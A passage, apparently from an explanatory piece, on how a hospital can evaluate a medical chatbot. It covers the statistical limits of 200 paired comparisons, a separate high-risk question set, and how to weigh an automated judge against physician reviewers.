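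Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a clear improvement but not a slight one, since the margin of error on a 50% win rate is about seven percentage points. They provide very little information about rare dangers. If physicians find no harmful answers among 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The hospital therefore needs a separate set of high-risk questions, such as those about warfarin, and should report those results separately.

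If the judge rates the new chatbot above the old one and the physicians don't, the hospital should keep the old one until it knows why they disagree. It can still use the judge between reviews to catch sudden drops in quality, but physicians need to label the new answers after each round of training.
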